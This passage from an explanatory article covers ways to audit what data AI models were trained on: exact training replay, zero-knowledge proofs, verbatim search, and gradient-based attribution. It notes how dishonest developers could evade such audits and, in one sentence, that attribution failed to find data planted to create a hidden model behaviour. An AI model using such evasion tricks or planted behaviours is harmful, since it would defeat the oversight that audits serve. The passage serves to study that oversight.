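or just under 10%. If the developer used forbidden data in 100 steps, it would be about 63%. Because ordinary training isn't exactly repeatable, the auditor also has to tolerate small discrepancies, which a dishonest developer might exploit. OPEN-1B avoids both problems, but its developers had to design the training for exact replay from the start.

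A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the data they used. Akgül and colleagues apply this to fine-tuning. The developer commits to a list of data sources, licences and processing steps, and the software generates a proof that a declared training program produced the new model from a public one, using data from that list. The proof can also cover quotas, such as a limit on the share of training data from one source.

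Proving one training step took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds, so a run of 10,000 steps would need about two to four days if the software proved them one after another. Anyone could then check the final 4 to 6 megabyte proof in less than 0.2 seconds. The proof required simpler calculations, which made the model slightly worse at predicting text. These results are only for training LoRA's small add-ons, and proving the full training of a large model would take much more computation.

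All of these methods depend on the list being accurate. If a curator has wrongly recorded the tourist board as the source of the ferry article, the proof will still be mathematically valid. Similarly, a developer could prove that it trained only on data labelled with the MIT licence even if that data included the pirated books in Books3.

Many designs also can't rule out additional data. The fine-tuning proof starts from a public model and doesn't cover what that model had already learned. A developer could have another model reword forbidden articles and then list the results as synthetic text. If the developer offers the model only as a service, customers also need a way to check that the developer is running the model the proof covers, such as remote attestation from a trusted execution environment (TEE).

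### Searching the training data

Anyone can search a public training set for an article. The Allen Institute's OLMoTrace instead starts from a model's answer. It highlights passages that also appear word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them.

The search relies on an index of every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. The software finds a phrase by repeatedly halving the index, which takes about 42 halvings for 4 trillion tokens. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, give an average search time of 4.5 seconds per query. They add that exact matching easily fails when text is slightly changed, which is common in code because programmers rename variables.

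Their own tool first uses a small neural network to convert the code into a list of numbers and retrieve the 100 most similar snippets in the collection. It then ranks these by comparing short sequences of characters, a method universities already use to detect plagiarism. In tests with 100,000 snippets and some renamed variables, the combination was about as accurate as the older method for fragments of 30 tokens and up to 5.4% better for fragments of 60 tokens or more. It also suits large collections much better, because the older method has to compare each fragment with far more of the data.

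The fragments in this test came from the collection itself, so each had a known correct source. Code written by a model may have many possible sources, or none. Gurioli and colleagues state that their tool doesn't show that a similarity results from memorisation.

A match shows that two texts are alike, but not that one caused the other. If a model writes "ferry services will resume on Monday", the search may find that sentence in the newspaper's article, but the model could easily have produced it without the article. A model can also learn the ferry's new timetable from the article and describe it in words that match nothing in the training data.

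Training-data attribution tries to estimate causes. It asks how the model's output would change if a particular document had counted for slightly more or less in training. A widely used approximation, which Nautival (2026) gives in *Traceprop*, is

influence of document i ≈ −g(output)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(i).

Here g(i) is the gradient of the loss on document i, and g(output) is the gradient of the loss on the output. H describes how the gradients change as the model's weights change. A negative value means giving the document more weight in training would reduce the loss on the output and so make the output more likely.

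Traceprop saves compressed gradients while the model trains, so the developer doesn't need to go through the data again. When Nautival fine-tuned models with LoRA, saving the gradients added 2.6% to the training time for a model with 1 billion parameters and 11.3% for one with 6.9 billion. Many developers would find the extra time acceptable.

It is less clear whether the answers are right. To check them, researchers retrain the model hundreds of times on different parts of the data and compare the actual changes in its output with the predicted ones. Nautival could do this only for a very small model, where the correlation between the two was 0.64 (1 would be perfect). For a model with 160 million parameters, no attribution method was distinguishable from noise. In another test, attribution was no better than simpler methods at finding examples that Nautival had deliberately mislabelled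 or planted to create a hidden behaviour. An attribution score for a large model is therefore a lead to investigate, and dividing royalties or assigning blame based on it would be risky.

The OLMo 2 experiment measured the causal effect of documents more directly, by comparing a model trained on them with one trained without them. But it measured how well the model predicted those documents, not what they contributed to its answers to users. Repeating the comparison for every disputed article would require a new training run each time.

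### What each auditor can see

What the public can see depends on the model. For a closed model, people can read its answers and the developer's summary of its training data, and sometimes get token probabilities. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can calculate those probabilities and run the membership tests. Only a few developers, such as the Allen Institute, also publish the training data, which lets outsiders find answers with an ordinary search that they could only estimate for other models.

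A court expert can potentially see much more. Once a case reaches court-ordered disclosure, the publisher can ask for internal messages, download logs and lists of datasets, and the expert may be able to search the training data if the judge orders access. Ertan and colleagues plan for cases where trade secrets, privacy law or contracts keep the data from the judge. Maini and colleagues suggest that an independent arbiter could at least get token probabilities that the company doesn't give its customers. But the publisher first needs enough evidence to bring the case, and the expert examines only what is in dispute.

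A regulator can read the public summaries and demand whatever else its legal powers allow. It can act without waiting for a publisher to sue, and it may not need to test the model, as in the Everalbum case. But a regulator that accepts a developer's list of sources without checking samples of the data is as likely as anyone else to miss the tourist board's reprint.

Developers have several reasons for keeping training data secret. Hohensinner and colleagues cite economic and proprietary concerns, similar to those xAI raised against California's disclosure law. Ertan and colleagues add privacy and contractual obligations, as well as the wish to avoid legal trouble. A dataset may contain personal information that nobody should publish, or articles licensed on the condition that the developer doesn't redistribute them.

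Auditors can address most of these concerns without asking developers to publish their data. A hash commitment reveals almost nothing about the data, and a zero-knowledge proof can confirm that a quota was met without revealing which documents the developer used. A developer could also let publishers search for their own articles without letting them download anyone else's. The search tool would need limits, because someone could otherwise use it to find out whether a particular person's medical record was in the data.

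Developers' concern about legal trouble is harder to answer, because better records can help the people who sue them. Anyone can search Olmo's training data for their own articles and complain about what they find. If a developer publishes nothing, they have to rely on statistical tests, which usually can't show that a particular article was in the training data. Openness is therefore currently a legal disadvantage.
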